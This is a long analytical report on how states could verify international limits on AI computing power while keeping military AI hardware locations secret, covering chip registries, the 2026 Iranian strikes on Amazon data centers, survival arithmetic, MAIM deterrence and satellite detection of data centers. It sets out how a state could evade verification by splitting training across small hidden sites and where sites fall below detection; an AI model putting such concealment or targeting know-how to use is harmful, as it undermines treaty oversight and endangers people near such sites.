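# Location secrecy for military AI hardware and the verification of international agreements on computing power

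## What location information is, and what compute verification needs to know

Compute verification means one government checking another's promises about how much advanced AI hardware it has and what that hardware is doing. It relies on the fact that training a large AI model takes weeks or months of calculation on thousands of specialized processors, all of which must be manufactured, shipped and installed. Unlike software, which can be copied at almost no cost, processors must stay in one place and draw power while they work.

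Most verification proposals therefore begin by locating the processors. Armed forces also use such hardware, and they have reason to hide it because an enemy who knows where a facility is can attack it. A government might refuse to sign an agreement solely because it requires disclosing every address, including military ones. But location covers several kinds of information, and a verifier does not always need all of them. Whether the government needs to refuse depends largely on which ones are required.

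### The hardware, the parties and a running example

An AI chip is a processor specialized for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Which chips count is a matter of convention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the criteria in US export controls, which are a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the maker markets it for data centers. The report is the fullest treatment of location as a goal in its own right. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, though the two researchers present the report's views as their own. "Compute" means the chips together with the calculations they perform, treated as a resource that governments can count and regulate.

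A data center is a building, or part of one, that mainly houses computers. Tens of thousands exist around the world, but probably only a small fraction hold AI chips. These chips are used for training or inference. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its internal numbers over vast amounts of data. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as a translation or a list of suggested targets. Most chips that can do inference can also train, which makes it difficult to regulate training alone. An owner may say that a hall of chips only answers users' questions, but the hall would look much the same if it were also training models.

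In any check, the prover is the state showing that it complies, and the verifier is the state or body checking it. Under a mutual agreement each state has both roles, so the United States must expect to disclose about its own chips whatever it demands to know about Chinese ones.

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a set size and to let each other monitor the declared runs. For illustration, assume the threshold is 10^26 operations and a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training, a plausible rate for an H100. Reaching the threshold takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 96 days for 30,000 chips, or about nineteen months for 5,000.

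With this arithmetic, a verifier that knows of all the chips, and has good evidence of what most of them did, can add up the chip-days that remain unexplained. If the total falls well short of 2.9 million, no secret run above the line took place. Scher and Thiergart end their scheme for monitoring training with an argument of this form, but they warn that it is hard to make because most methods of telling one workload from another leave room for doubt. They also assume that the opponent is a state that spends billions of dollars on AI and possibly billions more on defeating the checks. They want verification and enforcement to make cheating orders of magnitude harder for such a state, for example by making a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long, which would extend the 96-day run to over 26 years.

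### Why the checking starts with location

Scher and Thiergart examine locating compute as their first policy goal, before any check on what the chips are doing, because chips that nobody has located could be doing anything. In the running example, thirty thousand chips in an unlisted warehouse would invalidate the accounts in a little over three months, even if both governments reported everything else faithfully.

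The low-tech way to locate chips is a registry with inspections. Each government reports which data centers house AI chips, identifies and counts the chips, and updates the record when they change hands. Inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample of the listed chips is present. If visits are too rare to catch chips that leave in between, cameras and perimeter controls can monitor the site between visits. Nuclear weapons treaties offer some precedent for this kind of shared monitoring. This approach needs no new technology, but it requires governments to let foreign inspectors into their data centers.

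The high-tech method is for the chip, or a small secure processor attached to it, to report its own position, for instance by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world. Nobody has to enter the building, and the signals may reveal only the chip's general location. The weak point is the private key, a secret number in the hardware that the chip uses to prove its identity. Anyone who extracts the key can use it to make a device elsewhere pass as the chip. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away. That two-year minimum has now passed. MIRI's *Summary* of their report, a plain-language version from March 2026, repeats the warning that the designers of current chip security did not have a well-resourced attacker in mind.

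Both methods only confirm statements about chips that are already listed, and this gap matters more than either method's particular faults. An inspector who finds every listed chip in its place has shown that the list is correct, but not that it is complete. To check completeness, the verifier has to go back to manufacturing. Fewer than twenty facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could in principle count new chips as they are made and follow them to a data center. Existing chips are harder to account for. There are millions of them, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking beyond rough public estimates. For those chips, a verifier would depend on honest declarations, backed by intelligence work and whistleblowers.

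Large data centers are conspicuous, but Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on spotting them to find hidden chips. They think secret sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips may be detectable, but a cheat can split a training run among smaller sites connected by a network. With good enough links and software, six sites of 5,000 chips each would equal the 30,000-chip hall in the example. They conclude that monitoring may have to reach fairly small data centers. They would also like governments to gather chips into a few guarded facilities, because each additional site needs its own cameras and perimeter. A general worried about missiles would instead want small sites left unmonitored and hardware spread among many of them.

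In the same report, however, Scher and Thiergart write that chips with strong enough built-in controls might not need to be located at all, which bears directly on the military problem. Such a chip could, for example, run only while it held a valid operating license from an international regulator. The regulator could then govern it remotely without knowing which continent it was on.

That is true only of chips that carry the controls. Manufacturers could build the controls into new chips, provided that inspectors watched the factories closely enough to know that no chips left without them. Existing chips would need a retrofit, so someone would have to find and physically access each one. The controls would also have to withstand a state that can take chips apart in its own laboratory, with no time limit. The verifier would therefore still need to know where each chip is, but only once, at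 the factory or during the retrofit. For an armed force, this is much better than having to keep reporting where its chips are.

### Place, precision, freshness and function

The factory gate example shows why it helps to divide location information into its four components. An agreement can set each one separately.

Place is the position itself, usually a point or an area on the map. It can also be relative, as in "inside the container that both sides sealed in March", which holds wherever the container goes. Precision is how narrowly the information specifies the place, from a country down to a city, a building or a single rack. Freshness is how recently the information was true. A two-year-old address is still good for a concrete building with its own substation but useless for a trailer that moves every night.

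Function is what the hardware at that place does. It includes both the workload, meaning training or inference and its scale, and the user, such as a bank, a university, or an air defense command. People tend to confuse the two. The agreement in the running example concerns workload. If a verifier can establish that a cluster took no part in a large training run, it does not need to know for that agreement whether the cluster's inference served a hospital or a submarine fleet, though an adversary choosing targets would care a great deal about this.

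What a verifier needs varies with the question it is asking, as a few cases show.

| The verifier's question | Place and precision | Freshness | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this exported chip still in the country on its license? | The country | Within weeks | None |
| Is this chip in one of the 500 declared data centers? | That it is in one of them, but not which | As of the check | None |
| Does the count at this site match the registry? | The building and the room | The day of the visit | Enough to recognize an AI chip |
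| Is this hardware still in the enclosure that inspectors sealed? | Relative to the enclosure only | Continuous | None |
| Did this cluster join an undeclared large training run? | None, if its activity records are trustworthy | The whole period in question | Workload, but not user |

To calculate a national total, as in the first row, a verifier needs to know that a chip is in China but not which city it is in. In the second row, the United States wants to be sure that a particular chip is being monitored. If China has declared 500 data centers and all of them are monitored, the United States needs to know only that the chip is in one of them. Learning which one would not improve compliance, and it might make an attack easier, because an attacker looking for one valuable cluster would otherwise face 500 candidates.

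A list of 500 possible sites can protect a chip's location less than the number suggests. If 499 of the sites obviously belong to shopping and video companies, the remaining one is the likely location of a chip that serves the army. Providing the list also means disclosing 500 addresses, unless someone finds a way to commit to them without handing them over.

Vague location reports also cause problems for the verifier. A report that a chip is "in this country" is acceptable until something looks wrong and the verifier has no address to send an inspector to. The less an agreement reveals about location, the more the verifier must rely on something else, such as a key inside the chip, a seal on a container or a record of past activity, and the more damage follows if that fails.

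For military hardware, the question is whether one state can confirm what matters politically, such as the absence of a secret large training run, without learning where the other state's machines are. A satisfactory method has to detect cheating by the state being checked (the prover). It also has to keep the location secret from a verifier who analyzes every signal the check releases to find the hardware.

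### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China are not discussing such an agreement, but they do talk about AI more than they did a year ago. On September 24, 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, they announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In the official texts, both of which appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026".

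*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed a session for November 27, but it is unclear whether that exchange took place.

The agenda is better documented, and press reports of it do not mention compute verification. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the American side, set out his expectations on November 10. He spoke of exchanging practices for testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and the incident channel. An outside suggestion for the next topic, from Gilad Abiri in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), was what developers must do before they release a system, which also concerns models and companies. None of these accounts includes a proposal to count chips or disclose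 their locations.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centers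 abroad.

Contacts between the two militaries have also grown. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington in early November and another in Shanghai later that month on unsafe encounters at sea. It describes the fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year as days away. Scher and Thiergart wrote their proposals for a different political climate, in which the great powers approach AI with the kind of resolve the United States showed after the September 11 attacks.

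## Why a known location makes military computing vulnerable

An army has reason to object to a chip registry even when relations with the other side are good, because relations can sour within months and a data center stays in place for decades. Officers who regard AI chips as crucial to their strength will not want a foreign government to be able to find them all. A retailer has much less to fear from the same disclosure and might well accept it.

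### What an attacker can do with a location

Most simply, an attacker who knows where the hardware is can bomb it. A drone or missile needs coordinates accurate to within a few meters, but they can be years old if the hardware has not moved. The attacker does not have to hit the chips. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that data centers depend on cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines that stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline.

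An attacker can cut off a data center's power or communications without knowing exactly where it is. Knowing the district is enough for an attacker willing to black out all of it, although this would also cut power to the hospitals there, and the data center's own generators may keep it running for days. Similarly, breaking the main cables into a region isolates every data center in it from distant users, but hardware that serves people on the same base would keep working.

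Spies who know only which city the hardware is in can start looking for technicians, cleaners and suppliers to recruit, but they need to know the building to place a sensor close enough to record its power draw or radio emissions. These operations take months to set up, so they work best against hardware that stays in one place. Knowing the building also helps hackers in peacetime, because they can find out which utility, network provider and maintenance firm serve it and try to get in through one of them.

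A disarming first strike, meant to destroy the other side's ability to fight back before it can use it, requires the most knowledge of locations. If an army's air defense or targeting runs on AI, its data centers would be among the targets. The attacker needs to know which sites matter and have exact coordinates for nearly all of them, current at the time of the attack. A few gaps in this information can ruin the plan, since the surviving hardware may be enough to direct the retaliation. An army can therefore get a lot of protection against this kind of attack by hiding only some of its sites, though each exposed building remains vulnerable to bombing or spying.

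### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Until 2026 this danger was mostly hypothetical. At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. Some of these strikes hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to governments, banks and other businesses.

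AWS divides its facilities into regions and each region into at least three availability zones. Each zone consists of one or more data centers and has its own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, another is supposed to take over. The zones in a region lie within 100 kilometers of each other, according to *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026).

Amazon first said only that "objects" had struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on March 1 and started a fire, in a notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) reported that the company said a day later that drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the UAE and that a drone that came down nearby had damaged a facility in Bahrain.

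Much of what failed was supporting infrastructure rather than computing equipment. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted the power supply, and the water used to put out the fires did further damage. Firefighters shut off both the mains power and the generators. According to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, two of the three UAE zones were hit, one in Bahrain lost power for a long time, and about 60 services went down or ran badly. heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* breaks the total down into 25 services interrupted and 34 impaired. Banking, payment and delivery apps stopped working across the region.

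A second Bahrain zone failed in April, and the whole region went offline. By then most customers had moved their work elsewhere on Amazon's advice. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that on September 15 the company said it could not recover data and resources held only in Bahrain, or those held only in one of the UAE zones. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* quotes the company's update as saying that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services "are designed to withstand". A Wall Street Journal article from the same month, carried by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, counted more than 130 services still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, with five restored in each.

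Iran's Fars News Agency wrote on Telegram that the attack on the Bahrain facility was deliberate and aimed "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Revolutionary Guards made a similar claim before the April attack and threatened a list of American companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*.

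The US military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions. Several news organizations reported that it used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran. But nobody has shown publicly that any of this work was done in the damaged buildings. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian statement, and Kahn wrote a week after the attacks that it was not known whether they had affected US military computing.

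Iran's intentions are also less certain than the Fars statement suggests. The statement was about Bahrain, where Amazon reported a near miss that could have been accidental, since stray weapons were hitting Gulf cities that week. The two direct hits in the UAE are harder to explain as accidents. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles, in retaliation for what Iran called an American attack on the Darkhovin nuclear power project. Bahrain had not responded when Daily Pakistan published *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026). The Bahrain cloud region had already been offline since April.

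Keeping the function of Amazon's buildings secret did not protect them, whether or not the Fars statement was sincere. If it was sincere, Iran knew where the buildings stood and attacked at least one of them to learn what they did. An attacker can in principle learn something this way, by watching which services fail and who rushes to replace them. If the statement was an excuse made up afterwards, it still shows that suspicion of military use was enough justification.

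What a data center is used for matters more to an attacker who has to ration weapons, or who wants to hit the one site whose loss would do serious harm. A registry that listed each data center's user as well as its address would give such an attacker the same information that Fars said the strikes were meant to find out. Civilian sites would also be at risk, because the Pentagon's cloud program runs on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps.

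These were ordinary cloud facilities. AI data centers tend to be far larger, which makes them easier targets. Hindustan Times reports that they cost an estimated $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity.

### How much secrecy protects

Suppose an army runs its AI on 20 equal sites and an enemy has 20 weapons, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target. If the enemy knows where all the sites are, it can aim one weapon at each and destroy 20 × 0.8 = 16 on average, so 4 survive.

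Now suppose the same 20 sites are scattered among 200 positions that the enemy cannot tell apart. The enemy has to choose 20 positions to attack, and on average 20 × (20 ÷ 200) = 2 of them contain a site. It destroys an average of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 sites, and 18.4 survive.

More generally, with S sites among N positions, W weapons and a probability p that a weapon destroys what it hits, the average number of survivors is S × (1 − pW/N), provided there are no more weapons than positions. Keeping the other numbers fixed and varying N gives these results:

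| Positions the enemy cannot tell apart | Sites surviving on average, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 20 (every position is real) | 4 |
| 40 | 12 |
| 50 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 |
| 200 | 18.4 |

The first 20 empty positions save eight sites, while the last 100 save fewer than two. This is fairly encouraging for an agreement on compute. If a verification method revealed enough to halve the candidates from 200 to 100, the army would lose 1.6 more sites. If a second leak then cut the candidates to 40, the army would lose another 4.8. The army's losses therefore depend on how many candidates remain after everything the enemy has learned, both from the agreement and from its own spying.

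The number of weapons the enemy has also matters, because the formula depends on the ratio of weapons to positions. An enemy with 200 weapons can hit all 200 positions and leave 4 survivors, the same as if nothing had been hidden. Needing ten times as many weapons might be prohibitive with ballistic missiles, but it may not be with cheap drones. Iran launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE alone, by the Wall Street Journal's count.

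Sites are also protected when the enemy's information is out of date. Suppose the enemy has exact coordinates for all 20 sites, but half of the sites have since moved to places it does not know about. Only 10 of its 20 weapons are then aimed at places that still hold a site, and they destroy 8. The other 12 sites survive, even though no decoys were used.

The example leaves out some things that would favor the attacker. Real sites do not all do the same amount of computing. If one does half the army's computing and the enemy knows which, firing three weapons at it leaves it a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of surviving. The enemy may also get more than one salvo and learn from the first where the real sites are. It is also hard to make 200 positions look alike from above, because a working data center draws power and gives off heat that satellites can detect.

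### Alternatives to secrecy

An army that could protect its hardware in other ways would risk less by disclosing where the hardware is. The UAE, whose site was hardly a secret any more, is considering most of these protections. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location, near an air base that hosts US troops, was not public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

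Emirati officials are considering blast-resistant concrete, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, including the military's, sites inside mountains. In the example, hardening that cut a weapon's chance of success from 80% to 40% would leave 12 of the 20 known sites standing. Hardening would have to cut the chance to 8% to match the 18.4 sites that survive by hiding. That would be difficult, especially because an underground hall still needs power and cooling, which usually depend on equipment at the surface. The plans reportedly include backup power and cooling, probably for this reason.

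Dispersal protects better. If an army divides the same hardware among 200 small sites and publishes all the addresses, 20 weapons will destroy 16 of them on average, or 8% of the capacity. Hiding 20 large sites among 200 positions gives the same protection. Four of Reuters' sources say the campus in Abu Dhabi, originally a single block of 10 square miles, will now likely become a network of data centers across the country, although G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says that work is going ahead as planned.

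But 200 sites need 200 sets of guards, power connections and network links, and large training runs are less efficient when the chips are far apart. Distance affects inference less, which suits an army that mostly runs finished models. Inspectors would also have a harder job, with 200 sites to monitor. The sites also have to be far enough apart that one attack does not reach several of them. Iran hit two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE.

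Cloud companies usually rely on spare capacity to handle failures. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Chan that losing a single data center would be relatively unimportant to Amazon, but losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for the work. Roughly this happened, on a larger scale. Copies held elsewhere saved most customers' data, but chips are harder to replace because they can't be restored from a backup.

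In the example, an army that wanted 20 sites left after the attack would need to start with 36. If each site drew 100 megawatts, the 16 spares would cost at least $80 billion at the price quoted above. An agreement that capped the number of chips would make spares even harder to keep, because the other side could not tell idle military chips from chips held back for a secret training run.

Air defense can stop some weapons before they arrive. If it stops half of them, 12 of the 20 known sites survive. The UAE plans to add interceptors and electronic jamming, and Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, has suggested missile defense for data centers in the Middle East. But enough cheap drones can exhaust such a system. Air defense can also give away a hidden site, because a battery next to an unmarked building suggests that the building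 is important.

If hardening halves the odds of destruction and defenses stop half the weapons, each weapon's chance of destroying a site falls to 20%, and 16 of 20 known sites survive, not far short of the 18.4. A disclosed location therefore doesn't have to mean a lost site, at least for a rich state with years to prepare. But secrecy is cheaper, and it also works against agents, sensors and hackers, which concrete and interceptors do little to stop.

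Two papers from RAND, a US research organization, propose making resilience a national strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on changes that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the whole AI ecosystem harder to disrupt, so that an attack would achieve little and be less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If both sides followed this advice, they could tell each other more at less risk, because a list of addresses would be less useful to an attacker.

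A state can also deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. The Gulf strikes cast doubt on whether this works, since Iran attacked an American company's property while at war with the United States. But American and Israeli forces had already killed Iran's supreme leader and bombed its territory, so it had less to lose. The strikes are therefore weak evidence about whether the threat would deter a state at peace, which would be starting a war by striking first.

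### Whether exposed data centers could keep the peace

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that some data centers should remain vulnerable, because the threat of losing them would deter states from racing to build superintelligence. By superintelligence they mean AI that exceeds human abilities in all strategically important fields. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

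Delaney sets out the reasoning in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, and the United States would presumably expect the same if China got there first. Each would therefore use force to stop the other, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing the data centers and power plants behind the project. Since both sides can foresee this, neither has much to gain by trying to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it could be stable if governments take steps such as telling each other in advance how they would escalate, building data centers far from cities and allowing some transparency into what happens inside them.

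Hidden data centers are a problem for this scheme because a rival that can destroy only 1.6 of 20 sites, as calculated above, cannot credibly threaten to stop the project that runs on them. The rival might then strike early at whatever sites it can still find. If each side knew where the other's data centers were, neither would have that reason to strike early, and the verifier would have the addresses it wants.

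Wildeford argues against the idea in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that any plan to stop dangerous AI by force assumes outsiders can monitor progress and interrupt it before anyone builds a system smarter than humans. Knowing a facility's location does not meet that condition, because a rival could watch the building for a year without learning how close the model inside was to that point.

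*Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attack as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects become very resistant to both, only missiles would be left, and a state might have to choose between letting its rival win and risking nuclear escalation. Better computer security, which nearly everyone recommends, would therefore make the deterrent more dangerous to use. The paper also predicts that more efficient algorithms and training spread over many places will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for advancing AI, so attacking these exposed targets would no longer stop a rival's progress.

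Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that threatening to sabotage another state's AI is "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argues that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that sabotage against it is self-defense. It also argues that intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects, and cyber commands will prepare to attack rival data centers, whatever anyone writes about deterrence. That is probably right and makes the threat likely, but it doesn't make the threat stabilizing, because states can prepare to attack each other's data centers for years and still misjudge when the other side is about to act.

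The nuclear comparison also supports general disclosure less than it seems to. During the Cold War both sides' cities were exposed, but each side hid part of its nuclear force, mostly in submarines, so that the other would not gain from striking first. The data centers where a state might train a superintelligence correspond to the cities. Chips that run air defense or help command the retaliatory forces are closer to the submarines, and exposing them would make a first strike more attractive. Even if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, their argument covers large training sites and gives an army no reason to reveal its other chips. This is why some proposals would expose training but let military inference stay hidden.

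## How much an adversary can find without any agreement

An agreement on compute endangers an army's hardware only if the other side learns something new from the agreement. Some data centers are so large that a rival's planners almost certainly already know where they are, and declaring those sites would reveal little.

A full registry does less harm to an army if the enemy has already found many of its sites. In the earlier example, an army with 20 sites kept 18.4 of them on average when they were hidden among 200 positions and 4 when every address was known, a difference of 14.4. Suppose instead that the enemy's satellites and spies have already found 15 of the 20. The enemy can fire one of its 20 weapons at each of those and use the other five for second shots, which destroys 15 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12.8 sites on average. The army would then keep 7.2 sites without any agreement, and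 a full registry would reduce that by only 3.2.

China has more than 640 remote-sensing satellites in orbit, second only to the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran’s war effort*. The best Chinese commercial images are as sharp as those of Vantor, a leading American supplier. During the war with Iran, American companies restricted their pictures of the Middle East under pressure from the Trump administration. This hampered journalists and researchers, but Chinese companies kept publishing theirs. Most of the evidence below comes from open sources, so it probably understates what the American and Chinese governments can see.

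### Large sites

AI chips produce so much heat that most large AI data centers have cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. They also need rows of backup generators and a substation. Satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better show all three features. Warehouses and factories may have one of them but seldom have all three.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests this on two sites whose locations were public. The first is a 100-megawatt data center that the Emirati company Khazna is building in Ajman, where satellite images showed progress more accurately than the company's press releases. Khazna announced the project in October 2024, but an image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards already on the land. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but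 an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

The second site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, was already running, with 200,000 GPUs. The local utility had published the capacities of two of its substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third, visible in the images, was about as big as the 150-megawatt one, which suggested xAI would get another 150 megawatts. The utility's announcements confirmed this. In April 2025, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. By October, a satellite image showed 12.

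Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, does similar work on a much larger scale. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites in November 2025. Epoch AI now covers 99 sites in several countries, with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, an average of about 160 megawatts per site. The largest is Colossus 2, also in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the map included 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

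Epoch's researchers usually get a rough location from a news story, a company statement or a building permit, then search satellite images of the area. Once they find the building, they count its cooling units and the fans on each to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much power the computers can draw. Dividing this power by the power each chip needs gives a rough number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, for example, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. At the industry's standard 3 gallons per minute per cooling ton, and 4,396 watts per ton, that flow implies a capacity of 211.7 megawatts.

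Epoch AI's estimates are not always so close. In theory its cooling model can be wrong by a factor of two, although its results have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values Epoch had. When the researchers mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch also warns that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute.

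The method also works in China, where outsiders generally have fewer documents to consult. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia building by building. Two of the campus's three zones have enough cooling for AI, and the third does not. The researchers counted a building as operating when they saw vapor above the cooling towers or the colored smears that turning fans leave in satellite images. They estimate that the computers there draw 170 megawatts. According to *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, they checked their work by comparing the campus's cooling capacity (286 megawatts, including one building not yet in use) with the capacity of its substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts).

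But Horinger was never secret. Huawei had announced it, and work began with an official ceremony. Outsiders can evidently measure a large Chinese site once they know about it. Finding one that nobody has mentioned is harder, though researchers disagree about how much harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because the buildings can look too generic. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts.

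Their confidence rests on one test, as they acknowledge. Joshua Clymer's image-recognition software identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all of the smaller ones. This hit rate does not measure how many ordinary buildings the software would wrongly flag. If a country had a million large buildings and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have a thousand false leads to rule out. An intelligence agency could probably manage that, especially with informants and intercepted messages to narrow the search. An army should assume that its main rivals have found its sites of several hundred megawatts, because these take years to build and need their own substations.

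### Mid-size and small sites

Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's computing performance. The table gives their findings for three sizes of site. The last column uses the arithmetic of the running example to show how long a site would take to complete a training run of 10^26 operations on its own.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
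|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size | About 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | About 8 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units | About 79 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger buildings. An array of cooling towers beside a building this small therefore stands out.

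Its power consumption is less revealing. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. They thought this was probably an undercount, and companies have built many more since. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much power around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A rival would also need the electricity company's records, which a hostile state would not hand over. Still, the two kinds of evidence complement each other, since a building that looks ordinary from above may draw a suspicious amount of power.

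At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling equipment is no longer distinctive, and at 100 nothing else is either. The same air-conditioning units sit on 43% of American commercial buildings. A steady load of 100 kilowatts could be a cold store or a telephone exchange, and millions of American electricity customers fall into the same range. A container with that load is therefore very well hidden unless someone reveals where it is.

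The 10-megawatt line is a limit on power, so the amount of compute that fits below it depends on the chips. By Epoch's estimates, the Huawei chips at Horinger provide about 4,800 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts, and the chips in Colossus 2 about 11,800. A Chinese site that uses Huawei chips therefore becomes visible with less than half as much compute as an American one. But chips are becoming more efficient everywhere. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that in 2028 the Omaha site will have nearly 23,000 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts, enough to finish the example's training run in about four months.

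All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice, though they expect one at the top of that range to be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart guess that secret sites become detectable above about 50,000 chips. These estimates are uncertain because there is little public research on concealment and intelligence agencies don't publish what they can detect. Accounting for the chips that factories have produced is a separate way to check for hidden hardware.

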